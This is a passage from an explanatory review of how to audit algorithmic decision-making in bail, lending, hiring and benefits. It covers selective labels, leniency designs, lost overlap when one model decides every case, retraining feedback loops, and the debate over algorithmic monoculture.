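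A good result from contraction may be partly due to the lenient judges, because everyone who remains free has passed the judge's screening as well as the algorithm's. If lenient judges were unusually good at noticing threats or other things missing from the file, an algorithm working alone could not match the result. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm only on the releases of the most lenient fifth of judges and used it to predict the conduct of people whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had made better use of unrecorded information, the people they released would have behaved better than others with similar files, and the algorithm would have predicted too little misconduct among the stricter judges' releases. Its predictions closely matched their actual conduct.

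Contraction cannot evaluate a model that also releases people whom the judges jailed. To evaluate such a model, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. On that assumption, they estimated that an algorithm could reduce missed court dates by 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing missed court dates. These are the study's best-known figures, but they rest on weaker evidence than the contraction results.

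The working paper also considers the worst case for this assumption, in which every defendant whom the most lenient judges would have detained would have missed court. The algorithm would then reduce missed court dates by about 14 percent (58 percent of the original gain) or the number of people in jail by about 19 percent (44 percent of the original gain). The gains survive because most of them come from jailing high-risk people whom the judges released and whose conduct is therefore on record. For example, judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1 percent of defendants, and 56 percent of those released failed to appear.

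All these figures describe what would happen if everyone followed the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that only a pilot could show how judges would respond to it. The New York judges had a six-item checklist with its own release recommendation, so the study compared the algorithm with judges who already had some help.

### Comparing defendants who carry the same risk

Judges' records can also show whether a model treats racial groups equally. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, asked whether an algorithm would recommend release equally often for white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. Comparing recommendation rates alone cannot show this if the groups differ in average risk.

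Arnold and colleagues showed that an auditor doesn't need to know how each detained person would have behaved. Within each racial group, two formulas are enough:

share recommended for release among people who would commit misconduct = ρ/μ

share recommended for release among people who would not = (t − ρ)/(1 − μ)

Here t is the share of the group that the algorithm recommends releasing, which anyone can compute by running the algorithm on every file. The group's average risk is μ, and ρ is the share of the group whom the algorithm would release and who would commit misconduct. The auditor has to estimate μ and ρ for each group.

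Both estimates come from extending a line across judges, as in the two-judge example. In a longer working paper, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. If that judge's cases were assigned at random, μ and ρ could be read directly from the conduct of the people released. Without such a judge, researchers plot the figures for real judges against their release rates and extend the trend to 100 percent. This method doesn't require monotonicity, but it assumes the trend continues beyond the most lenient judges.

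The study used 595,186 New York cases from the same five years, heard by 268 judges. The algorithm was again a set of boosted trees and did not use race. For white defendants, μ was 34.6 percent and ρ was 22.6 percent, so the algorithm would have released about 65 percent of those who would commit misconduct. For Black defendants, μ was 43.6 percent and ρ was 21.3 percent, so it would have released about 49 percent of that group. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the racial gap in release rates was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

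Averaged over both kinds of defendant, the algorithm recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for equally risky Black defendants. The overall gap was 10.4 points, so differences in risk explained only about a quarter of it. A simpler regression-based tool had a gap of 6.7 points between equally risky defendants.

Arnold and colleagues also calculated the gap using only released defendants, as an auditor without judge identifiers would have to do. The result was 1.2 points lower. Selective labels had little effect on this measure in New York, but finding that out required the judges' records, and the effect could differ in another court.

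This finding is compatible with the more favorable one from Kleinberg and colleagues, who report that a suitably designed algorithm could reduce both crime and racial disparities in who is jailed. They compared the algorithm's decisions with the judges' own, whereas Arnold and colleagues compared white and Black defendants under the algorithm. An auditor should make both comparisons, because an algorithm can be less unequal than the judges it replaces and still treat equally risky people of different races differently.

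### Judges who override a recommendation

Many courts already give judges a risk score for each defendant, and a court that is considering removing the judges needs to know what they add to the score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied this in a large mid-Atlantic city. The working paper (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool added up points for factors such as age and prior arrests, and gave each defendant one score for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. The highest score for new arrests triggered a recommendation to detain. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

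Some judges override a tool only because they want to release more people, or fewer, than its designers did. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80 percent of defendants with a rule that released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. Judges had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, so the researchers estimated the group's misconduct by taking the trend across judges with different release rates and extending it to the point where everyone in the group would be released. Among defendants with the lowest scores, at least one judge had usually released everyone, so the estimate required little extrapolation.

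An estimated 90 percent of judges (standard error, 6 points) had more misconduct among the people they released than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate. The remaining 10 percent did better. The published paper reports the same split. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points.

The finding depends heavily on knowing which judge heard each case. When Angelova and colleagues ignored the judges and allowed for every possible outcome among detained people, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. When they extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst outcomes beyond that point, the share was still at least 87 percent. The main result therefore depends little on extending the lines past the most lenient judge.

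Their more surprising finding, that 69 percent of judges did worse than random selection, is less certain. It depends on an estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would have committed misconduct if everyone had been released. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those committed misconduct. These figures imply a rate of only about 9 percent among the detained defendants, so the judges would have been detaining safer people than they released. But the 14.7 percent estimate has a standard error of 1 point, which becomes about 6 points for the much smaller detained group, so the detained defendants may well have been as risky as the released ones, or somewhat riskier. The researchers themselves report a standard error of 14 points on the 69 percent.

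The better judges seem to have made good use of information that the algorithm lacked, and their advantage was not just luck. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after they allowed for statistical noise. The estimates were too imprecise to identify individual judges reliably, but a court that is thinking of automating every decision could still ask what kind of information the better judges relied on and try to record it before they leave. In the researchers' survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money when they set bail.

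These judges had all seen the tool's recommendations, so the study does not show how they would have decided alone. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Trials that randomize whether a judge sees the algorithm's recommendation can measure this effect directly.

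All three bail studies tested older statistical tools that worked from a limited set of recorded facts, and the newest decisions in them date from early 2020. They provide little evidence about how well an AI model that reads a whole case file would perform in 2026. The methods still apply, because an auditor needs only the new model's recommendation for each old case. But the auditor must give the model the file as it stood on the day of the decision, and the model's developers must not have trained it on the outcomes of those cases.

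### Learning from several deciders' records

Developers can also train a model on these records, because one judge may release the kinds of people another always detains. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows when such records determine the risk exactly and when they give only a range.

For defendants with the same recorded characteristics X, the exact formula is

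risk = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

where D is 1 for release and 0 for detention, Y is 1 for misconduct, and Z identifies the judge. Cov stands for covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. With two judges, the formula divides the gap in recorded misconduct by the gap in release rates. If all the defendants in the two-judge example had the same file, the result would be (14.4 − 9.0) / (80 − 60), or 27 percent.

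This is again the risk of the marginal defendants, which the formula assigns to everyone with that file. That is correct only if the people on whom the judges differ are, on average, as risky as the rest. Chen and colleagues give three situations in which the formula works: the file contains everything that helps predict the outcome; the unrecorded facts that influence judges are unrelated to those that influence conduct; or all judges respond to unrecorded facts in the same way, so that a given fact changes every judge's chance of releasing the person by the same amount. They consider such conditions too strong for many real settings. In the example, an average of 27 percent would require a misconduct rate of 63 percent among the 200 people whom the lenient judge detained.

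Without these conditions, the auditor can find only a range for the share of defendants who would commit misconduct if released. The low end assumes that none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and the high end assumes that all of them would have. The range is 14.4 to 34.4 percent from the lenient judge's records and 9 to 49 percent from the strict judge's. Both judges' defendants came from the same pool, so the true share must lie in both ranges, and therefore in the lenient judge's narrower one. Chen and colleagues proved that no narrower range is possible without further assumptions. The estimates of 21 and 27 percent both lie inside it, and the auditor cannot tell from the records alone which is closer to the true share.

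The strict judge's records do not narrow the range in this example, but they could for particular kinds of defendant, because a judge who is strict overall may be the more lenient one toward, say, people accused of drug offenses. For each kind of case, the range can be no wider than the lowest detention rate among the judges. If every judge detains every defendant of a certain kind, the range runs from 0 to 100 percent and the records contain no information about those defendants' risk.

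A range can still be enough for a decision. If a court wants to release everyone whose risk is below 40 percent, it can release people whose range is 14.4 to 34.4 percent. If its limit is 25 percent, the records don't show whether these people's risk is below it. Chen and colleagues designed a training method that minimizes the model's error in the worst case the ranges allow.

The researchers tested the method on 10,459 approved home loans with known repayment outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers, hid the outcomes of the applications these officers would have refused, and trained models on the rest. The method's advantage over ordinary training on approved loans grew as unrecorded information influenced the officers' decisions more. Training on ranges worked better than training with the exact formula, even when the formula's conditions held, perhaps because the formula divides one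 uncertain estimate by another. The experiment supports the method, but real loan officers may behave less consistently than simulated ones.

Another approach, from *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), fills in outcomes where deciders agree. As Chen and colleagues describe the method, it treats consistent refusal by several deciders as evidence that the outcome would have been bad. Applied to the 200 people whom both judges would detain, it would count all of them as cases of misconduct and put the average risk at 34.4 percent, the top of the range. This is reasonable if the judges agree because they recognize real danger. But if they share a prejudice, the model will learn it, and there will be no recorded outcomes for these people that could reveal the mistake.

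Disagreement between deciders is useful for training as well as for auditing. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) makes this argument with a theoretical model of résumé screening, in which an algorithm trained on past human decisions can remove their bias only if those decisions were noisy enough. Inconsistent screeners sometimes let through the kind of candidate they usually reject, and the employer then finds out how that candidate performs. If the screeners are consistently biased, the algorithm will reproduce the bias or make it worse.

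### Records to keep before the handover

A court or agency that is not ready to run these tests can still preserve the evidence for them. It should keep the following records for every case that a person decided:

- A code that identifies the decider and stays the same from case to case. Kleinberg and colleagues worked with anonymous codes, so the archive does not need names.
- The way the case reached that decider, including the office, date, shift and assignment rule, with a note of any swap or exception. Without this, no one can later show that lenient and strict deciders received similar cases.
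- Everything the decider could see at the time. Angelova and colleagues collected copies of the reports that judges had read. Kleinberg and colleagues had detailed information only on each defendant's most serious charge, although the judges saw all the charges.
- Any score or recommendation, the version of the software that produced it, when it appeared, and whether the decider saw it. If possible, the archive should include a period before deciders saw any recommendations. Dates matter here, because Angelova and colleagues had to drop 12,848 cases in which the risk score was not dated within a week of the bail decision.
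- The full decision and what came of it. For bail, this means the amount and conditions, whether the person actually went free, and whether another authority had asked for a hold.
- Later outcomes, with dates, until the last cases decided by people have run their course. These should include convictions and earnings as well as misconduct, because the effect question depends on them.
- A sealed set of cases that the model's developers never see. Kleinberg and colleagues put 203,338 cases aside for a final test. The set contained all the cases of some randomly chosen judges, a random selection from the other judges, and everything from the last six months.

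## What can no longer be measured when one model decides every case

Suppose the court in the two-judge example now gives all its cases to one model. The model is a deterministic rule, meaning that it always gives the same decision for the same inputs, and it releases 70 percent of defendants. The court still divides cases between two courtrooms by lottery, but the same model decides in both. Apart from chance, the courtrooms now have the same release rate and the same employment rate a year later, say 44 percent. The formula for the effect of release becomes

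effect of release = (44 − 44) / (70 − 70) = 0/0

Zero divided by zero has no definite value. The two employment rates would match whether release helped people, harmed them or made no difference, so the records are compatible with any effect. In real data, the rates would differ slightly by chance, and an auditor could mistake the resulting ratio for an estimate of the effect. If the release rates were 70.2 and 69.9 percent and the employment rates were 45 and 44 percent, the formula would give an impossible effect of 333 percentage points.

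The court also can no longer estimate how risky the marginal defendants are. Suppose it releases 700 of every 1,000 defendants, and 16 percent of those released, or 112 people, commit misconduct. The average risk of all defendants could then be anywhere from 11.2 percent, if none of the 300 detained people would have committed misconduct, to 41.2 percent, if all of them would have. Researchers call these limits worst-case bounds, and the distance between them always equals the detention rate, here 30 percentage points.

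The bounds are even wider for the effect of a decision, because each person's record lacks one of the two outcomes. Suppose 392 of the 700 released people have jobs, as do 51 of the 300 detained. If the model had released everyone, between 392 and 692 people would have jobs. If it had detained everyone, between 51 and 751 would. The average effect of release could be anything from −35.9 to +64.1 percentage points. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls such limits "Manski-type" bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. For a yes-or-no outcome they are always 100 points wide and always include zero, so they cannot show whether a decision helps or harms.

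### Why more cases do not narrow the range

The missing condition is overlap, also called positivity, which requires every kind of case to have some chance of each decision. The propensity e(x) is the probability that a defendant with file x goes free, and overlap requires

0 < e(x) < 1

When cases are randomly split between two judges, a marginal defendant has a propensity of 0.5, because half of such defendants get the lenient judge. When the model decides every case, the propensity is 1 for some defendants and 0 for the rest.

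Overlap can exist even when each judge is predictable. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) trained a separate model on each magistrate judge's decisions and found that small, simple formulas captured most judges' behavior. But in some cases the judges differed substantially, and similar defendants got unequal treatment. A court with ten such judges has ten nearly deterministic rules and a lottery that assigns each case to one of them. When the rules disagree about a defendant, the lottery gives that defendant some chance of each decision. With only one rule, assignment can no longer change the decision.

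More data of the same kind reduces only the error from chance. With 1,000 defendants, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 16 percent misconduct rate extends about 2.7 points either way. With a million defendants, it extends less than 0.1 point. But the model would detain 300,000 of the million, and nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released, so the bounds would remain at 11.2 and 41.2 percent.

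An auditor can narrow the range by assuming that detained defendants are on average at least as risky as released ones, which raises the lower bound to 16 percent. This assumption is plausible if the model is good, but an auditor can't rely on it to test whether the model is good.

Auditors also have a harder time estimating missing outcomes from similar cases. When human judges made the decisions, an auditor could often find a released defendant whose file matched a detained defendant's. Under a deterministic rule, no released defendant has the same inputs as a detained one. The auditor must therefore extrapolate from released defendants whose inputs differ, although people just on either side of a cutoff may still be similar enough to compare.

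### What the judges' records never contained

The model causes only part of this uncertainty. The judges' records never showed how the 200 defendants per 1,000 whom both would detain would behave if released, or how detention would affect the 600 whom both would release. The lenient judge's records alone left a range of 20 points for average risk. If the new model releases the 600 and half of the 200 marginal defendants, that range widens by 10 points because the model detains the other 100.

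The court's loss is greater than it looks from those 10 points, because the court can no longer observe some marginal defendants released and others jailed. That comparison was its only direct evidence about the effect of release. But a model that ranks defendants differently from the judges may release some people whom both judges would have jailed, and their conduct will be new evidence.

A court cannot record everything that influences a judge, but it can save every input a model receives, along with the software version. Nothing outside that record, such as a threat in the courtroom, can then have influenced the decision, provided that staff do not select or edit the inputs and no one overrides the result. However, a complete record does not restore overlap, which requires similar cases to receive different decisions.

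### Rerunning the model on altered cases

When the inputs are saved, an auditor can remove a prior arrest from a defendant's file and run the model again to see whether the decision changes from detention to release. The result is a counterfactual decision, meaning what the model would have decided about a different file, and it is direct evidence of how the model uses prior arrests. It doesn't show the counterfactual outcome, which is how the defendant would have behaved if released. However many versions of each file the auditor tests, the average risk could still be anywhere between 11.2 and 41.2 percent.

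Researchers have long run a similar test on people by sending employers fictitious applications. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with four varied résumés each. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The test is cleaner with a model, because an auditor can submit the same application many times and change only the name.

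But such tests usually cover only one step in a longer process. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 hiring studies in which only 13 covered job offers, even though substantial further discrimination occurred after the callback. Similarly, a fair model score may lead to an unfair decision if staff are more suspicious of some high scorers than others.

A language model's answers may also depend on how the auditor asks. An earlier study of charitable aid reported that the same models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent five models 40,726 requests, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The models rated applicants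 from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applicants.

The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. The hiring data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one in the earlier study, but the lending and triage data were not.

Other features of the test mattered at least as much as race. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places in the rankings, about twice the largest demographic effect (0.094 standard deviations compared with 0.049), although chance could explain the difference. When the four applications were otherwise identical, the models ranked the candidates equally every time, whether their names suggested different races or they merely had different hobbies. Asked in an open question what such a request was for, the models described it as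 a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time, but only 2 percent of the time when the applications also varied in quality. An auditor can therefore learn little from an obvious test about how a model will rank real applicants, who are never identical.

When Black and white applicants had the same applications, a change of wording changed Black applicants' ratings relative to white applicants' by 0.01 points. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly concluded that it lowered them by 0.32 points, a figure from a part of the test where the two groups had different applications.

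These results suggest that an auditor should use the format the agency uses, vary the order of candidates and make the test cases look like ordinary ones. Planting a known bias also helps show whether the test can detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran measured a disparity of 0.48 after planting one of 0.50, but their test was unreliable for disparities of 0.10 or less. Two of the five models also ran on services that added randomness the researchers could not control. An auditor should therefore run each unaltered case several times before attributing a changed decision to a changed fact. A simple bail formula has none of these difficulties, because it scores one person at a time and always gives the same result for the same facts.

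### Deciders who share a recommendation

An agency can lose much of the variation between deciders while people still make every decision. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 percent of defendants and a strict judge releases 60 percent. After both start to receive the same model's recommendations, their rates move to 75 and 65 percent. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 10, which doubles the width of the confidence interval for the effect of release. The court would then need four times as many cases to estimate that effect as precisely as before.

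The direct measurements of whether people agree more when they use AI come from medicine, and the results vary. All are on scales where 1 means perfect agreement. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection*, a study of children with brittle bones, agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 per examination when they used AI. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, agreement among five clinicians rose from 0.49 to 0.61. But *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* found almost no change, from 0.584 to 0.573. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, found rises of 0.03 to 0.06 that were not statistically significant.

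Convergence can be good for patients. In the hip study, the less experienced clinicians also became more accurate, so some of the lost disagreement was error. In the study of brittle bones, radiologists did not simply copy the AI. At least five of them disagreed with it in 86 instances, and they were right in 76 of those.

No one seems to have published a comparable measurement for judges or caseworkers. Indirect evidence suggests that their decisions still vary considerably when they use an algorithm's recommendations. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports wide variation in how far judges follow risk tools. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* reports that judges set bail or ordered detention in 41 percent of the violent felony cases in which the tool had recommended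 release without bail. Rambjer (2025) could still use the nearly random assignment of jobseekers to caseworkers at a public employment service where an algorithm recommended who should enter which program. None of this shows whether the deciders differed more before the tools were introduced. An agency could find out by comparing the spread in their grant rates before and after.

Convergence may go further where superiors enforce it. The Diplomat (2019) reported that some Chinese courts had tried to develop software that alerts a judge's superiors when a ruling differs significantly from those in similar cases. The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) argues that China's court technology increasingly puts uniformity and control ahead of judges' discretion. Such alerts could plausibly have that effect, but without measurements of how far rulings have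 converged, this remains an argument about incentives.

### Software that chooses the decider

A leniency design also fails if deciders differ but cases are no longer assigned at random. In October 2020, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) began routing applications with an algorithm. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Needs to Improve Oversight and Implementation of Patent Classification* (2023) explains that the algorithm matched an application's technical classification to the applications each examiner had handled before. Applications for similar inventions could then keep going to the same specialist, so a difference between two examiners' results might reflect the inventions they reviewed instead of their leniency.

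In a July 2022 update to a post on examiner studies, the patent law blog Written Description (2017) stated that the new system "eliminates any quasi-randomness". This may be too strong, because USPTO's *Routing and Docketing of Applications* (2022), a section of the office's manual, lists other factors the software uses, including the size of an examiner's docket. An application might therefore go to a lenient examiner only because a stricter colleague had a full docket that week. Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams, who pioneered the use of patent examiners as instruments, told Written Description that strict random assignment is unnecessary if assignment is unrelated to how applications would have fared. Whether that holds under the algorithm needs to be tested on applications filed since 2020, and no one seems to have published a measurement of how much chance remains.

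IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's Increased Automation of Patent Assignments* (2022) reports that a tool for predicting which art unit will receive an application became more accurate over time. This doesn't weaken leniency studies, because they compare examiners within an art unit. They would be weakened if the individual examiner also became predictable, which the article suggests may happen under full automation.

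The patent office paused the transition in August 2022, after examiners complained that they were receiving applications they were not qualified to examine. A year later it had no timetable for returning to the new system. The manual still described automated routing in March 2026, but much of that text dates from July 2022, before the pause. Researchers studying applications from these years need to know how the office routed each one.

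Routing software sometimes replaces managers' choices rather than a lottery. At Peru's environmental enforcement agency, managers used to assign complex cases to experienced analysts. In a field experiment with 95 analysts and 1,405 cases, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, found that an algorithm removed this link between complexity and experience. It also reduced the share of cases finished on time by about 5 percentage points, from about 40 percent, though the evidence for that drop is fairly weak (p = 0.07 in one test). The algorithm may have made analysts easier to compare, since managers had been giving hard cases to particular people.

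An agency can have good reasons to stop assigning cases at random. Ryan, Suh and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) studied child protection investigators, who decide whether to place a child in foster care. They used random assignment of investigators to estimate how well each one performs, then designed a system that would assign cases according to those estimates. *Reforming Rotations* proposes similar reforms for other tasks that offices assign in rotation. Assigning child protection cases this way could protect more children, but the agency would find it harder to update the estimates as investigators gained experience or left, because investigators would no longer handle comparable cases.

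Software can also preserve random assignment. The Arkansas Judiciary's *Automatic Judge Assignment* describes a setting that lets a court assign judges at random or by weighted caseload. In Poland, the Ministry of Justice built a platform to allocate cases to judges at random, according to IRCAI's *Random Allocation of Judges System*. An agency that buys routing software should ask whether it can assign cases at random within groups of qualified deciders, and should record which setting it used.

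### Retraining on the model's own decisions

Agencies and lenders often retrain a model on recent cases. If the previous model decided those cases, it also determined which outcomes the next model can learn from. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* proved that retraining on such cases can take a model as far from the right one as its settings allow. Performative prediction is the study of models that change the behavior they predict, for instance when applicants adapt to a lender's rule, but the proof holds even if nobody's behavior changes.

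It uses a deliberately simple example, which is easy to picture as lending. Every applicant would repay. Nine tenths of them are of type A and one tenth are of type B. The model has a single adjustable number θ, which can range from zero to some maximum, and it predicts

chance that type A repays = 1/(1 + e^θ)

chance that type B repays = 1/(1 + e^−θ)

The lender accepts anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 50 percent. If it could observe whether every applicant repaid, the best value of θ would be zero, and it would accept everyone. But if the first model has any θ above zero, the lender accepts only type B. All of them repay, so retraining raises θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 3, the model gives type B a 95 percent chance of repaying and type A a 5 percent chance. The lender's records look excellent, because everyone it accepts repays, close to the 95 percent predicted.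 But it refuses type A, who make up nine tenths of its applicants and would all have repaid. The example shows that retraining can go this badly wrong, but not how often that happens.

The same selection can hide discrimination. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, consider equality of opportunity, a standard that requires people who would repay to have the same chance of acceptance in every group. Suppose a lender accepts 90 percent of such people in one group and 45 percent in another. An auditor who looks only at accepted applicants will find a 100 percent acceptance rate in both groups, so the measured gap will be zero whatever the true gap is.

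A lender can fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, but this may create errors of its own. For the gap between two groups in the share who would repay, Valdrighi and colleagues showed that

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

where r is the share of each group that the lender refuses and ε is the average error of the predictions for those refused applicants. If the lender refuses 40 percent of one group and underestimates their repayment by 10 points, the measured share for that group will be 4 points too low. The auditor can calculate r from the records, but ε depends on outcomes that no one observed.

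*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* proposes retraining against the worst case that the missing outcomes allow. Without further assumptions, a refused applicant's chance of repaying could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Assuming that similar applicants have similar chances narrows the range. Suppose the chance can change by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of distance between two applicants' files. If an accepted applicant has a 60 percent chance of repaying, a refused applicant one unit away must have a chance between 45 and 75 percent. In simulated lending with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, this method came closer than the alternatives to a model trained on every outcome. A doubly robust estimator, a standard correction that relies on overlap, performed very badly.

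The main simulations gave the method the correct limit on how quickly repayment changes. A real lender with a deterministic threshold could not estimate that limit from accepted applicants alone, because repayment might change much faster among the people it refuses. Another experiment estimated the limit from a small group of applicants whom the simulated lender had accepted at random.

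## Whether one decider learns less than many

A model that retrains on its own decisions may never get the data that would show which of its refusals were mistakes. Several deciders might learn more as a group, since one may try an option that another has given up on. If so, a court that replaces its judges with one model also becomes worse at discovering which decisions work.

Researchers use the term "monoculture" for the use of one algorithm to make all decisions of a given kind. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if a farm plants a single crop. Most of the debate concerns hiring and lending, where many firms could buy the same screening software. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examined the main objections and found monoculture less harmful than its critics suppose.

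The best-known objection to a shared algorithm is that every firm will reject the same people. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) describe such an algorithm as a bottleneck that controls access to many opportunities, and argue for several routes past it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, 10 people end up without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. If they do share one, a firm whose first choice has been hired elsewhere takes the next person on the list.

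That reply holds only if the number of jobs is fixed. A bail court has no fixed number of releases, so detaining one defendant does not open a place for another. But having many judges still doesn't give a defendant many chances, because only one judge decides the case, unless there is an appeal.

Another objection concerns accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagined two firms that each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking or a more accurate one that both can buy. Under certain conditions, both firms will choose the shared ranking even though they would hire better people on average if each used its own. An error in the shared ranking can affect both hires, whereas a second firm with its own ranking would assess the remaining candidates independently. This result gives courts little reason to keep many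 judges, since a second judge does not normally reassess the first judge's cases.

### Learning from two options

Another objection is that a single algorithm may explore too little, meaning that it too rarely makes decisions that don't look best now in order to learn their outcomes. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection and say that the literature had not developed it, although Jain and colleagues had mentioned it briefly.

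The setup is a two-armed bandit, a standard model of learning named after the slot machine. People arrive one at a time, and each gets one of two options, which succeed with unknown probabilities μ₁ > μ₂. Everyone starts with the same N₀ past results for each option, where N₀ is small. Each choice adds only the chosen option's result to the record. Choices are greedy, meaning each person gets the option with the higher recorded success rate.

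Suppose a benefit office can send jobseekers to a training course, after which 60 percent find work, or to coaching, after which 50 percent do. Five people have tried each. By bad luck, only one of the five on the course found work, compared with three of the five who had coaching. A greedy office, which always picks the option with the better record so far, now chooses coaching. Coaching's recorded success rate settles near 50 percent, while the course's stays at 20 percent because nobody takes it, so the office will almost certainly never try the course again.

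In Hedden and Raghavan's model, everyone under monoculture learns from one shared record. Without monoculture, there are k separate groups, and each sees only the initial results and its own. They proved that, over a long enough period, monoculture makes an outside observer who pools all the records more likely to fail to identify the better option.

The proof rests on the fact that greedy choice eventually settles on one option for good. Let p be the chance that it settles on the worse one, given the initial results. With one shared record, the observer's long-run chance of failure is p. With separate groups, there are three possibilities:

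- Some groups settle on each option. Results for both keep accumulating, so the observer learns both success rates.
- All groups settle on the better option. The observer learns its success rate, and the worse option's recorded rate stays below it.
- All groups settle on the worse option. Only then may the observer still fail in the long run, and the chance of this is pᵏ.

Since p depends on the initial results, the comparison uses averages over them:

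average of p > average of pᵏ

If p, the chance that a group settles on the worse option, were always 20 percent, three groups would all settle on it 0.8 percent of the time. But a misleading start raises p for every group. If p is 35 percent after half of all possible starts and 5 percent after the rest, it still averages 20 percent, but all three groups settle on the worse option about 2 percent of the time. That is well below the 20 percent for a single group, so separate groups still help a great deal, though less than they would if p were the same after every start.

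The proof covers long periods, so Hedden and Raghavan also simulated 1,000 choices, with both success rates drawn from a bell-shaped Beta(2,2) distribution between 0 and 1. The observer failed less often as the number of groups rose, and monoculture did worse for every N₀ they tried.

In the theorem, each separate group is as likely to settle on the worse option as a single shared system would be, so in the long run the average person fares no better with separate groups. A court or benefit office gains from having them only when someone pools their records and changes the policy. Pooling also works only if the groups serve similar people. The model assumes they do, but a court needs to assign cases by lottery to ensure it. Real judges may not learn from outcomes at all. Their differences can still help an auditor, but judges who share a prejudice may all avoid the same option.

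### Hiring from a shared list

In the two-option model, any number of people can choose the same option, but two firms cannot employ the same person, so Hedden and Raghavan also simulated hiring, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds. In each round, the firms took turns hiring the remaining candidate they expected to perform best, and then every firm saw how all the hired candidates had performed. The firms based their initial estimates on five results per candidate. Under monoculture, all firms saw the same five results, while in the alternative each firm saw its own five.

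Averaged over 1,000 runs, firms with separate impressions hired better people than firms under monoculture, and an observer with all the records made fewer mistakes about which candidates were best. This held for every number of firms tested. But the firms with separate impressions also had more information. Ten of them started with 50 results per candidate between them, while ten firms under monoculture started with five. When Hedden and Raghavan gave a single algorithm all the separate impressions, the firms using it hired better people than the separate firms did, and the observer learned roughly as much. The two-option model is better evidence for the benefit of variety itself, because all its groups start with the same results.

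### Which replies apply to courts and benefit offices

Hedden and Raghavan give several reasons why monoculture may explore more than their theorem implies. They leave criminal justice and medicine to later work, and most of their reasons are weaker where one authority decides each case.

They point out that Google, Netflix and LinkedIn already experiment by showing users results that they do not rate highest. A poor search result wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but jailing someone is too serious for a court to experiment with so freely. A model with a fixed cutoff will not experiment unless someone designs it to. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that users in a market would accept an algorithm that experiments, because nobody wants to buy a worse car to inform later buyers, and a market has no planner to choose the right algorithm. A court system can choose one, provided that it can justify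 the experiments to the people affected.

Another reply is that small differences among users produce exploration without deliberate experiments. Some people have unusual tastes, some like risk and some ignore recommendations. This applies to a court only while judges can override the model. Defendants cannot choose release to see how it turns out, so full automation would remove this source of exploration.

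Hiring also forces exploration, because firms that share a ranking cannot all hire the top-ranked person. A benefit office with 500 training places must likewise go 500 names down its list. But bail and disability benefits have no set number of places to fill, so if a model's cutoff excludes a certain kind of person, the agency won't have to accept any such person to fill a place.

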